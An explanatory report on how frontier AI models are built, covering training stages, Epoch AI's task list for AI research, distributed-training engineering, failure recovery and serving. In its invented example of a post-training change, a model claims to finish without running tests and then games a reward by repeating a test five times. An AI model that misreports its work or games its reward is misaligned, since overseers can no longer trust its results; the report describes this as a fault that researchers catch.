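# The human work behind frontier AI models, and how automation is changing it

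## What is a frontier model, and what stages does building one go through?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as drafting text, answering scientific questions, writing software and operating a computer, whereas earlier AI programs each did one job. In late 2026, frontier models included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI announced Astra on 17 November as its "new frontier model" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

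It makes more sense to think of the frontier as a group of models than as one winner, because rankings depend on how the models are measured. In November, PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* that Fable 5.2 had passed Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, with 65 points. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 led only at its maximum setting; one step down, the leading models tied at 62. On Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers, Carbon ranked first and Fable 5.2 eighth in the last full week of November, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) from the Chinese news site IT之家.

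All of these models are neural networks, which are very large sets of connected calculations whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, explains that a training procedure gives the network examples and adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes. Programmers do not write the model's abilities as instructions. Human work therefore goes mostly into tasks around the network, such as choosing the examples, writing the training procedure, running it on thousands of chips and judging the result.

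### The stages in order

Published accounts of the process agree on its outline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists six stages, from data collection to monitoring the released product. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists four: sourcing data, pre-training, post-training and integration into a working system. Neither lists the small-scale experiments that come before a big training run as a separate stage, though much of the judgement in AI research goes into them.

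The leading companies disclose little about how they carry out each stage. The best-documented example comes from a university. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six models whose data, code and training logs are public. In the team's own tests, the largest model, with 375 billion weights, is competitive with other strong open models but falls short in expert-level science. The paper is a better guide to the order of the stages than to the scale of the work at Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.

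Developers first turn raw text, code and images into a cleaned and sorted training set. Teams remove duplicates, filter out harmful material and balance topics and sources, which can take a lot of labour. Developers also generate synthetic data. The K2 Team, for example, used software to produce roughly 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of synthetic text for pre-training. The choice of material affects what a model knows, and according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, researchers have found that curation at this stage also greatly affects how the finished system tends to behave.

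Developers next run small-scale experiments, using a modest amount of computing power, to turn ideas into a recipe, which is a settled choice of network design, data mix and training settings. The standard tool is the ablation, an experiment that changes or removes one element of a recipe to measure its effect. A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so the K2 Team used its experiments to predict how each data mix would score at full size, rather than picking the mix that won in small ablations. It ended up with more web text. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) at the chip company NVIDIA describe a related problem in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*. Scores taken early in training did not reliably predict how good a model would be at the end, so they put each candidate through a short, fixed round of later training before comparing them.

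Pre-training is the first and largest training stage. It uses the data set, the recipe and an enormous amount of computing power to produce a "base model", which has broad knowledge but little polish. The model reads a stretch of text and predicts the next token. The training software then compares the prediction with the real token and adjusts the weights to make the right answer more likely. This happens trillions of times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that a leading developer needs weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for this stage. The largest K2-Horizon model was pre-trained on 15.1 trillion tokens.

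Many developers now add a stage called mid-training, in which the model continues the same exercise on a smaller, more carefully chosen body of text. The K2 Team used about 1.9 trillion tokens for this stage. During it, they increased the amount of text the model could take in at once from 32,000 tokens to 512,000, so that it could work with long documents.

Post-training covers the later stages, which use examples, feedback and practice tasks to turn a pre-trained base model into one that follows instructions and completes work. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate demonstrations of good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it tries tasks, and the training software adjusts it according to a score for each attempt. Sometimes the score reflects human preferences. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer. Each RL task needs a place to attempt it and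 a way to score the attempt, and developers call the whole package an RL environment.

The K2 Team used RL to train five specialist versions of its largest model, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while declining to answer when it should. Each trained in a setting such as a search engine or a conversation with a simulated user, and a verifier scored the outcome. The team then averaged the specialists' weights into one model, which took a few minutes. It tested the merged model, found gaps, and prepared a last round of fine-tuning to close them. RL took 4.7 days of running time and fine-tuning took 8.6.

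Testing a candidate model produces scores, a list of faults and evidence for deciding whether to release it. Developers publish part of the results in a document called a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers whether the model makes false statements, resists users who try to talk it out of its safeguards, and obeys restrictions. It also includes evaluations by two outside bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has chapters on whether the model could help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the improvement of AI itself.

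The last stage is release and serving. The developer uses the tested model, a large stock of chips and a good deal of ordinary software to run a product that answers users, and receives complaints and usage data in return. A product such as ChatGPT combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters. People have to keep these systems running. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a research institute's attempt to catalogue the tasks of AI research and development, lists the upkeep of live systems under its own heading, next to the monitoring of training runs.

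### Why the work is not a production line

A fault at a late stage of AI development often sends people back to an early one. When the K2 Team applied its mathematics training to its smallest model, the model's outputs became far less varied, so the team switched to alternating rounds of mathematics and coding. Two of its other small models began producing repetitive outputs after long practice tasks. The team collected these outputs and built an extra training stage from them.

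The stages can also repeat by design. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that made RL for reasoning famous, went through fine-tuning, then RL, then fine-tuning again on the best outputs of the RL model, then more RL. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes frontier training as a loop in which each stage supplies material for the next.

The development of whole models overlaps as well. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* says the company released new model families in April, July and early September 2026, and GPT-6.2 followed in November. If pre-training alone can take months, a company on that schedule must build several releases on one base model or work on several models at once, and it probably does both.

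This makes the human work hard to count or classify by stage. Epoch AI considered sorting its catalogue by pre-training, post-training and serving, but decided against it, partly because a task such as writing code for an experiment would appear under every heading. Training logs are also an incomplete record of what people did. The K2 Team's timeline shows how long each run took but leaves out the gaps between runs, when the team was preparing data, running ablations and waiting for machines. A good part of the human work probably took place during those gaps.

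### What goes in, and how models get better

Building a model takes compute, data and labour. Compute is the computing power provided by chips, along with the software and buildings that keep them working. Data is everything the model learns from. Labour is the people, from the researchers who design the recipe to the workers who label examples. Pre-training uses vast amounts of compute and data, while post-training needs less compute and a lot of labour, although synthetic data is reducing the labour. Acquiring all three to develop a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

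Developers can improve their next model with more compute, better methods or better data. For most of the past decade, the gains came largely from bigger training runs. More recently, developers have gained more from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before answering, which also use compute but at later stages.

*K2-Horizon* contains a fairly clean example of a better method. The team trained two models of similar total size on the same data. One used its whole network for every token, while the other used only a fraction of its network for each. The second model scored within a few points of the first on every benchmark while using about one-seventh as many weights per token.

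The clearest case for data comes from NVIDIA, where Singhal and colleagues gave one version of a model 500 billion tokens of mid-training, then fine-tuned it and a version without mid-training in exactly the same way. The version with mid-training scored 64.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, compared with 60.7 for the other. The extra tokens also required extra compute, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of better data, and the routes are hard to separate in practice.

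Each of those routes depends on people, who have to find better methods, assemble better data and keep the chips doing useful work. Testing ideas also uses compute, so a laboratory with brilliant researchers can still make slow progress if it has too few chips.

### Engineering, research and agents

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divided the work of building a frontier model into two broad categories. Engineering is writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research is deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out which ideas to try next. The distinction is useful because running an experiment well and choosing which one to run are different skills.

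Many tasks need both engineering and research. When a training run keeps crashing, the cause may be a faulty setting, which is an engineer's problem, or a flaw in the recipe, which is a researcher's, and nobody knows which until somebody has looked. Anthropic describes a wave of crashing training jobs as evidence about engineering, and a few paragraphs later lists the question of why a training run kept crashing among its researchers' open-ended investigations. Speeding up training code also needs both, though it looks like pure engineering. Anthropic treats its standard test of this skill as a miniature research loop because the work consists of proposing a change, measuring it and trying again.

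Shared tools also make the stages harder to separate. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one piece of software that runs the model and updates its weights in pre-training, mid-training and RL. When engineers make it faster, researchers can run more experiments with the same chips. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from unglamorous repetition: "we scale something up, see what breaks, fix it, and try again."

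Until a few years ago, people carried out every round of that cycle. AI agents now carry out some of them. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. After a person states a goal, the model proposes an action, such as running a command. The software around the model, known as scaffolding, carries out the action and returns the result. The model then reads the result and proposes the next action. A chatbot, by contrast, returns code for the person to run.

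For example, a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave the company's Claude model a little text and access to the cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, isolated the debugging option that caused the crashes, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this took about two hours and would normally take two to three days. Those are the company's own figures for a case it chose to publicise, and they are little help in judging how often an agent fails.

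Anthropic expects the human part of the work to narrow towards choosing problems and deciding which results to trust. In the GPT-6.2 card, as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI calls Astra its first externally released model to meet the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement on the company's own risk scale. Both companies sell the systems they are describing, and neither claims that people have become unnecessary. What do the people who build frontier models do now, and what will developers still need people for as agents take over more of the work?

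## Which tasks make up the work of improving a model?

Economists who study automation usually divide a job into tasks, because a machine rarely takes over a whole job at once. A lawyer may leave the search for old cases to software but still argue in court. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) distinguishes three ways to automate a task, using technology that replaces the worker, makes the worker more productive, or lowers the skill the task requires.

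The standard list of tasks for the United States is O\*NET, a government database of occupations. The version used in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) has 923 occupations and 18,796 tasks. It marks each task as core or supplementary and records how often workers do it, from hourly to once a year or less. O\*NET's own research centre reviewed 19 major studies of AI's effect on work and found that most relied heavily on the database. They typically rated tasks or skills, then added up the results by occupation.

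AI use looks much more widespread when counted by occupation than by task. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), economists matched O\*NET tasks with data on what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do. They found that AI carries out at least one task in 555 of 872 occupations (64%), but those tasks made up only 2,347 of the 17,925 entries in their list (about 13%). For most of the 2,347, people mainly worked alongside the AI system rather than handing the task over.

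O\*NET's task lists are too coarse for AI research. Its nearest occupation is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 tasks. The first is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". As Epoch AI points out, that covers almost everything an AI engineer does. Choosing a training recipe and restarting a crashed job would both count. If AI systems became excellent at restarting jobs but stayed poor at choosing recipes, nobody could tell from a rating of that task.

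### What eight researchers described in 2024

To get a finer picture of the work, Owen, a researcher at Epoch AI, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for an hour each and published the results in August 2024. Three worked at large industry laboratories or had recently left one. The others came from open-source projects, universities and a start-up. The sample was small, and the interviews predate the agents that companies now use. One participant judged what AI could do by GPT-4, a model from 2023.

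The participants described six kinds of work: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. The first four form a loop, which can contain smaller loops. For example, a researcher testing a new network design may get a strange result, form a hypothesis about the cause, and run a smaller experiment to check it before returning to the original question.

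Six participants stressed that the choice of problem and plan largely determines whether a project is worth doing, but their accounts suggested that making this choice takes relatively little time. Coding and debugging take up most of the working day. One participant expected to need about five rounds of debugging to get a fairly complex training method working.

All eight participants thought AI would automate engineering before it automated creating hypotheses or analyzing results. Owen lists writing a first version of an experiment, debugging, and monitoring training runs among the tasks that are easier to automate. Coding assistants were already improving, a person can often check quickly whether a bug is gone, and much monitoring is repetitive. Choosing a research direction and interpreting results are harder to automate because they require deep reasoning about new situations. Some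 engineering is also hard to automate because people rarely write it down. One participant spent much of their time on problems in large computing clusters that would never appear in a research paper, so a model would have little chance to learn about them from published text.

Several participants worried about reliability. If an agent tries a new method and reports that it failed, the researcher may not know whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake. A researcher who has to redo the work to find out has saved no time. Another participant doubted that handing over the coding would help at all with truly new research, because researchers learn which decisions went into the code by writing it themselves.

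The predictions for the next five years differed widely:

- Two participants were pessimistic. One of them called a productivity gain of 20–50% an optimistic upper limit.
- Four expected better assistants but little full automation.
- Two expected agents to write code and run experiments from plain-language instructions, which by their own account of their time could automate half or more of their work.

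Participants disagreed about how much time automation would save even when they considered the same technology. Owen asked what would happen if an agent could run a well-defined experiment by itself, such as replacing one component of a model and measuring the effect. One participant said that "60% of my time would be automated". Another thought it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project".

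The two optimists' forecasts have been the most accurate so far. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) judge that the leading developers are close to having agents execute all research work, three years before the five-year forecasts end. Their report, from the safety organisation Apollo Research, relies mostly on the companies' own statements and aims to alert policymakers to the risks. They also describe people as still setting the broad direction, which fits the order in which all eight participants expected tasks to be automated.

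### Epoch AI's task list

In June 2026, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho proposed an "O\*NET for AI R&D" in Epoch AI's newsletter, where posts give their authors' views and not necessarily the institute's. They used earlier studies and brainstorming to list more than sixty tasks in six categories. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) names the categories as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate.

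Denain and his co-authors listed two parts of a task separately if AI would plausibly automate them at very different times. They also went into more detail on tasks that depend on taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a post-training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI could do them.

The six categories are a fairly good match for the work that Owen's participants described. The table roughly pairs them with tasks from his interviews and with his 2024 conclusions about automating those tasks.

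| Category | Similar tasks from the interviews | Outlook in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Choosing a research direction; thinking of ways to improve a system | Harder |
| Design | Planning an experiment; adapting an existing idea | Unclear |
| Build | Writing a first version of the code; fixing bugs; making mature code faster | Easier for the first two, unclear for the third |
| Run | Checking logs; resolving faults during training; dividing computing power between jobs | Easier for the first two, unclear for the third |
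| Analyze | Deciding whether results support a hypothesis; working out why a system behaves as it does | Harder |
| Communicate | Coordinating with colleagues; writing papers and documentation | Not rated |

Each category has inputs and outputs. For Run, the input might be a finished benchmark (a standard set of test problems) and the software needed to use it, and the output would be the final scores. Run has three subcategories: monitoring training and test runs, keeping the hardware working, and keeping the live service stable for users. Each subcategory contains individual tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI systems automate it.

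The ratings depend on who drives the work and who checks it. The next table paraphrases Epoch AI's scale and adds examples based on one task, an ablation that compares two mixes of training data.

| Rating | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | AI adds nothing | A researcher writes the code, runs the comparison and plots the scores alone |
| 1, marginal | AI is handy for looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text, but the work stays the same | The researcher asks a chatbot what a setting does and carries on as before |
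| 2, assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI drafts the script; the researcher checks every line and starts the run |
| 3, collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces | An agent writes the code and runs it; the researcher chooses the settings and puts the results together |
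| 4, leads | AI does most of the task from a general request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | The researcher asks which mix is better, sends the agent's first answer back, and accepts the second |
| 5, autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement | Agents compare new mixes as data arrives, and nobody checks each comparison |

The step from 3 to 4 probably matters most for the people involved. A researcher is still busy throughout a task rated 3, but could supervise several tasks rated 4 at once if checking the results doesn't take too long. A high rating doesn't mean that AI does the task well or that the task now takes less time.

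In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper about an open model for mathematics and search, nine core contributors rated 11 kinds of task in their own work on a scale from 1 to 5, which resembles Epoch AI's scale but defines the levels differently. The team settled on 4 for experimentation and monitoring and for deployment engineering, 2 for designing the model's architecture and its learning algorithms, and 3 for everything else. Nine people's ratings of one project are weak evidence, but they follow the same pattern Owen found two years earlier.

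Larger developers have also used the framework. OpenAI sorted its coding agents' work into the six categories and found that high-level planning was still rare, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Anthropic applies the 0 to 5 levels to its own task tree and index.

### One change, from idea to release

An invented example shows how the categories fit together. Suppose a company's model is good at fixing software but often reports that it has finished without running the program's tests. Someone proposes changing the post-training recipe so that reinforcement learning also rewards the model for checking its work.

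The people involved are mainly research scientists and research engineers. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, says these two roles drive research at most frontier companies. They correspond roughly to Anthropic's split between research and engineering.

The work begins in Decide. A scientist spots the problem while reading the model's failed attempts, and suspects that the current scoring covers only the finished code. An agent searches old experiments for anything similar. The scientist then has to persuade a team lead that the idea deserves computing power more than the other proposals do. The lead agrees to a small trial.

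In Design, the scientist plans to train two copies of a small model in the same way, one with the old scoring and one with the new. The scientist also decides in advance that success means more correct repairs with no loss of other skills. An agent drafts the plan and suggests further measurements, but the scientist chooses the model's size.

Most of the coding happens in Build, and an agent does it. The research engineer asks the agent to write the new scoring code and adapt a few hundred RL environments. The engineer takes particular care when reading the code that awards points, because a model in training may find a loophole, such as running an empty test to collect the reward.

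In Run, the engineer starts both training jobs. An agent watches the logs and restarts a job when a chip fails, while infrastructure engineers look after the whole cluster. When the new version's score suddenly jumps, the agent raises an alert, and the engineer decides to let the run continue.

The team can explain the jump only in Analyze. The agent's charts show more correct repairs, but when the scientist reads some of the model's attempts, they find that it now runs the same test five times in a row. The idea may still be sound, and the fault may be in the scoring code, which rewards every check. The engineer limits the reward to one check per change, and the team repeats Build, Run and Analyze. This time the model keeps the gain in correct repairs without repeating tests.

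In Communicate, an agent drafts a memo and the scientist corrects it. Colleagues working on other parts of the recipe ask whether the change will interfere with theirs. Their discussion brings the work back to Decide, where research leads choose whether to include the change in the next large training run. A mistake now costs far more than it did in the trial. The large run also combines this change with many others, so it may be impossible to tell afterwards how much this one helped.

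Testers then examine the complete model, and senior staff decide whether to release it. Pistillo and colleagues write that people still make consequential go/no-go decisions, and they mention chief executives, chief scientists, safety committees and the officers responsible for company safety policy. After the release, reliability engineers keep the service running, which is again part of Run.

On Epoch AI's scale, the coding in this example would rate about 4, the analysis about 3, and the original choice of idea 1 or 2. The agent saved the engineer days of work, but the project still depended on somebody noticing the problem and later doubting a good result.

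### What a task list can miss

Denain and his colleagues based the ratings on their own judgement and call them "quite subjective". They invite AI researchers to correct both the ratings and the tasks, and suggest that internal tests could eventually provide a firmer basis.

They also hope to track the share of tasks that AI has automated, though they acknowledge that nobody yet knows which tasks AI would have to take over for progress to speed up dramatically. A simple count would treat all tasks alike. If agents took over 30 of 60 tasks, the share would be 50% whether those tasks had filled four-fifths of the working week or one-fifth. O\*NET records how often people do a task and whether it is central to the job, but Epoch AI's ratings contain no such weights. Weighting tasks by hours would solve only part of the problem, since Owen's participants spent little time on the decisions that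 mattered most.

Lists of this kind leave out some work. Toner and colleagues point out that an AI company also has to raise money, hire people, buy or rent computing hardware and manage its offices. These activities don't improve a model directly, but research would soon stop without them.

The list also describes how people do research, and AI systems may make progress in quite different ways. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo that summarises an experiment. Human colleagues need the memo, but agents that share information differently may not, so the task could disappear without being automated. New tasks can also appear. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people may spend more time verifying that AI systems have designed and run experiments correctly. If so, nearly every task on a list based on today's work could be automated while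 researchers remained as busy as ever.

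## What do the engineers who build and run training systems do?

A single chip would take far too long to train a frontier model, so developers spread the work over thousands of chips. Engineers have to keep those chips working together for weeks. Most developers use GPUs (graphics processing units), mainly from NVIDIA. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs (tensor processing units). In Epoch AI's task list, the engineers' work falls mostly under "Build" and "Run".

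The fullest accounts come from organisations that release their models openly. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) is old for this field but unusually frank about what went wrong. Google gave a shorter account of a frontier model in *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and Ai2, a non-profit research institute, describe smaller runs in more detail. All four report on their own systems, and nobody outside appears to have audited the figures.

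### Splitting a model across chips

The model first has to fit into the chips' memory, along with the records needed to update its weights. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* estimates that training SmolLM3, a small model with 3 billion weights, would take up 74 of the 80 gigabytes on an NVIDIA H100 GPU. To make room, the engineers split each layer of the network between two GPUs, a technique called tensor parallelism. They then ran 192 copies of the model, each on its own pair of GPUs, and trained each copy on different text, which is called data parallelism. After every training step, the copies combined their adjustments to the weights.

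The halves of a layer exchange data constantly, so the team put them on two GPUs in the same server, which could exchange about 900 gigabytes per second. GPUs in different servers could exchange about 50 gigabytes per second.

Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion weights and had to be split in more ways. In pipeline parallelism, successive groups of layers sit on different chips, and the text passes from one group to the next. Meta's main arrangement used 8 GPUs for each tensor split, 16 pipeline stages and 128 copies, for a total of 16,384 GPUs. For long texts, the team also divided each text among 16 groups of GPUs and cut the number of copies to 8. The first and last pipeline stages had extra work, so the team removed a layer from each to keep them from delaying the others.

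This work requires understanding the model's mathematics, the chip's memory and the network, and still involves a lot of trial and error. Meta's engineers wrote software to predict how much memory each arrangement would need and how fast it would run. Hugging Face timed each arrangement for five steps. For an earlier guide, the company ran over 4,000 such experiments on up to 512 GPUs, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face explains how train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"*. Adding chips eventually stops helping. If communication takes up a tenth of each step, no number of chips can make training more than ten times faster.

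Engineers judge a training system by model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that is used for the model's own calculations. Meta reached 38–43%, and Hugging Face planned for about 30%. Much of the rest is lost while chips wait for data from memory or from other chips.

### Writing kernels and feeding the chips

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Standard software includes kernels, but specialists write their own where the standard ones are slow. They often "fuse" several operations into one kernel so that the chip doesn't have to fetch the same numbers from memory repeatedly. To do this, they have to understand both the calculation and how data moves inside the chip. In *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 attributes an MFU of 41% on a model with 32 billion weights to custom kernels and other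 changes, such as saving backups in the background. AI agents now do some of the work of writing kernels.

Engineers keep speeding up the code after training begins. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training job on 1,000 GPUs at TikTok's owner that went through 28 separate runs in ten days. Faults ended some of the runs, and engineers ended others to install faster code or change the training method. MFU rose as the job went on. After a change, engineers sometimes reran the last few steps to check that the new code gave exactly the same results.

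A fast kernel with a small error can do more harm than a slow but correct one. In one month of ByteDance's largest jobs, engineers traced 62 crashes to programs reading or writing the wrong part of a chip's memory. The engineers' own code caused 41 of these crashes, and the underlying hardware or system software caused the other 21.

Data pipelines read the training text, shuffle it and deliver it to the chips fast enough to keep them busy. SmolLM3's pipeline failed within hours of the start of training. The team's 24-terabyte data set had overfilled a shared storage system, which began moving files to slower disks, so the team copied the data to every server instead. Copying it to a replacement server took an hour and a half, so they kept a spare server with the data already loaded.

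Training still slowed down at intervals. When the engineers saw the same slowdowns on a single server, they ruled out faulty hardware and looked at the software. The program that loaded the data was building an index that grew with the planned length of the run. They switched to an older loader, but it read long documents in order, so one bad file of code could fill a whole batch. They fixed this by reshuffling the data, which took an hour. The team had seen none of these faults in its trial runs, which were about a hundredth as long.

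### Watching a run

Engineers mainly watch the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. It should fall smoothly. A sudden spike may pass on its own, or it may mean the run is failing, in which case engineers can skip a bad batch of data or change the settings.

A training run can have a serious bug even when its loss curve looks healthy. About two days into SmolLM3's relaunched run, after roughly 1 trillion of the planned 11 trillion tokens, the team compared its test scores with those of an older model at the same point. The older model was scoring better, even though it had little more than half as many weights. The team had already tested nearly every other change, so it suspected the tensor split. It trained a small model with and without the split and found that both halves of each layer had started from the same random numbers. The engineers found and fixed the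 bug within a day, but they had to restart the run from the beginning. They caught it only because they had kept the older model's scores.

Engineers also have to watch the chips for problems. In a Hugging Face stress test, one overheated GPU cut the speed of data exchange across 16 servers from 350 to 100 gigabytes per second. A chip can also produce wrong numbers without reporting an error, which is called silent data corruption, and those numbers then spread into the other chips' updates. ByteDance's engineers once needed more than eight hours of testing to find the machines responsible. For *Gemini 2.5*, Google's software immediately repeated any suspicious step and compared the results, which usually identified a faulty chip within minutes. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and only 6% of those repeats revealed a real hardware fault. According to *Google's Training Supercomputers from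 TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026), Google has since built protections against corruption into the Ironwood chip.

### Recovering from failures

Because the chips work in step, one failure can stop the whole job. The training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current state. After a failure, a person or an automated system has to replace the broken server, load the last checkpoint and repeat the lost steps. *LLM360 K2* (2025), which describes an open model trained on 480 GPUs, reports that hardware trouble occurred almost every week and that four servers were kept as spares.

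In a 54-day period of Llama 3's pre-training, the job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, for maintenance or changes to the settings. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every 3.1 hours. The table groups them using the counts in Meta's paper.

| Cause of unexpected interruption | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs, including their memory | 268 | 64% |
| Software bugs and dependencies | 56 | 13% |
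| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8% |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 | 8% |
| Other server parts | 21 | 5% |
| Unknown | 7 | 2% |

Meta gives the GPU share as 58.7%, but one percentage in its table doesn't match its count, and the counts give a share of 64%. Meta attributes about 78% of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware faults, which works out to one such stop roughly every four hours. Wan and colleagues cite a hardware failure every 2.78 hours, but that interval fits Meta's total for all stops, including planned ones and those caused by software bugs.

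Chips in a big cluster are not necessarily less reliable than chips in a small one. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, reports one or two GPU failures a week for BLOOM, an open model trained on 384 GPUs. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 43 times as many GPUs, and at its failure rate per GPU, a cluster the size of BLOOM's would have had slightly less than one failure a week.

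Despite all these stops, Meta lost less than 10% of its training time. Only three incidents needed significant manual work, and software handled the rest. When Meta trained an earlier model, OPT-175B, dealing with failures took up 56% of the time, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) found that developers still usually restarted failed jobs by hand, and *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) reports the same practice.

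The best systems now recover from failures very quickly. Wan and colleagues report that ByteDance kept a job on 9,600 GPUs doing useful training for 97% of a three-month period. Google's hardware failed several times an hour during the Gemini 2.5 run, but the system carried on with fewer chips and lost only tens of seconds each time, rather than the ten minutes or more it once would have. Google's chips were computing 93.4% of the time, but about 4.5% of the steps they computed were repeats or returns to an earlier point, so roughly 89% of the time went into new progress. Developers define these percentages differently, so small gaps between them mean little.

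Engineers now spend less time restarting jobs and more time building recovery software and investigating failures that it can't identify. ByteDance's engineers took more than an hour and a half to diagnose one job that had frozen without an error message. To avoid such delays, their system may remove a whole group of suspect machines without finding the faulty one. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) reports excluding any machine that has failed before, even after a repair.

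Engineers also have to manage planned stops. Of the roughly 55,000 incidents that ByteDance logged in three months, 17% were deliberate restarts to change code or data. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a Swiss open model, was trained on a supercomputer shared with other projects, and for part of the time training ran only at night and at weekends. When the operators upgraded the supercomputer's software, they tried each change on a small group of machines first.

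### What a faster or steadier run is worth

The length of a run follows from a simple formula:

days = total calculations ÷ (chips × calculations per second per chip × share of time spent training × 86,400)

A run the size of Llama 3's takes 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations on 16,384 GPUs. At 41% MFU, each GPU does 400 trillion calculations per second. This example assumes that the job spends 90% of its time training and that a GPU costs $2 an hour, the price Ai2 used to work out the cost of Olmo 3. The next table shows how the run's length and cost change. The figures are illustrative and are not Meta's actual bill.

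| Case | MFU | Time spent training | Length | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 41% | 90% | 75 days | $58.6 million |
| Less downtime | 41% | 97% | 69 days | $54.4 million |
| Code a tenth faster | 45% | 90% | 68 days | $53.3 million |
| Both improvements | 45% | 97% | 63 days | $49.5 million |
| Downtime as bad as OPT-175B's | 41% | 44% | 153 days | $120.0 million |

Making the code 10% faster saves about a week and $5.3 million, slightly more than cutting downtime from 10% to 3%. A team that already trains 97% of the time has little left to gain from better recovery, but it may still be using less than half of its chips' theoretical speed. A company that owns its chips has already spent most of that $5.3 million, so it mainly gains an extra week on the cluster for other work.

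Smaller teams may have more downtime left to cut. The main training stage of *Olmo 3* took about 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and 35 days on 1,024. At the speed Ai2 reports, those GPUs could have processed about 6.9 trillion tokens in that time, but they processed 5.5 trillion, or 80% of that. Ai2 says the time includes restarts after crashes and other engineering problems.

### Serving the finished model

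A training run follows a plan, but users of a live model send requests at any time, and the answers vary greatly in length. While a model writes an answer, the chip must store intermediate results for all the text so far, so memory can easily run short. One remedy, PagedAttention, allocates memory in small blocks as an answer grows. Meta used it to generate candidate answers for Llama 3's training data, and output more than doubled.

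Hardware also fails while models are serving users, who are waiting for responses. IBM has reported that 2–5% of the hardware in its AI clusters fails each month and that many of the failures require repair by the manufacturer. *ReviveMoE* cites this as a reason to design services that can recover without the broken machine.

Reinforcement learning (RL) combines serving with training, because the model must generate many attempts before the software can adjust it. In asynchronous RL, both happen at once on different chips, and the Apertus team calls this a new type of workload for its cluster. Ai2 made its RL training four times faster through better methods and infrastructure, but still lost at least one day of a five-day run to instability.

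### Buying, housing and powering the chips

Someone has to decide how many chips to get before training can start. Hugging Face rearranged the same formula to calculate how many GPUs it needed to train SmolLM3 in four weeks. The answer was 379, and the team secured 384, which suited the way it planned to split the model. If it had overestimated MFU, it would have had too few chips to finish on time.

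Large companies design whole buildings around training. Meta's Llama 3 cluster had 24,000 GPUs, with 16 in each rack and 192 racks in each of eight groups. The network had less capacity between groups than within them, so the scheduling software had to account for the layout. Google's TPU v4 system puts 64 chips in a rack and runs 96 optical links out of it. Forty-eight optical switches join 64 racks into one machine of 4,096 chips. In earlier Google systems, each job needed a block of neighbouring idle chips, which became much harder to find as jobs grew.

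Electricity and heat can also limit training. Tens of thousands of GPUs may pause at once while they save a checkpoint, then restart together. At Meta, this could make the data centre's power use jump or fall by tens of megawatts in an instant, which the company said was "stretching the limits of the power grid". Training also ran 1–2% slower around midday because of the heat.

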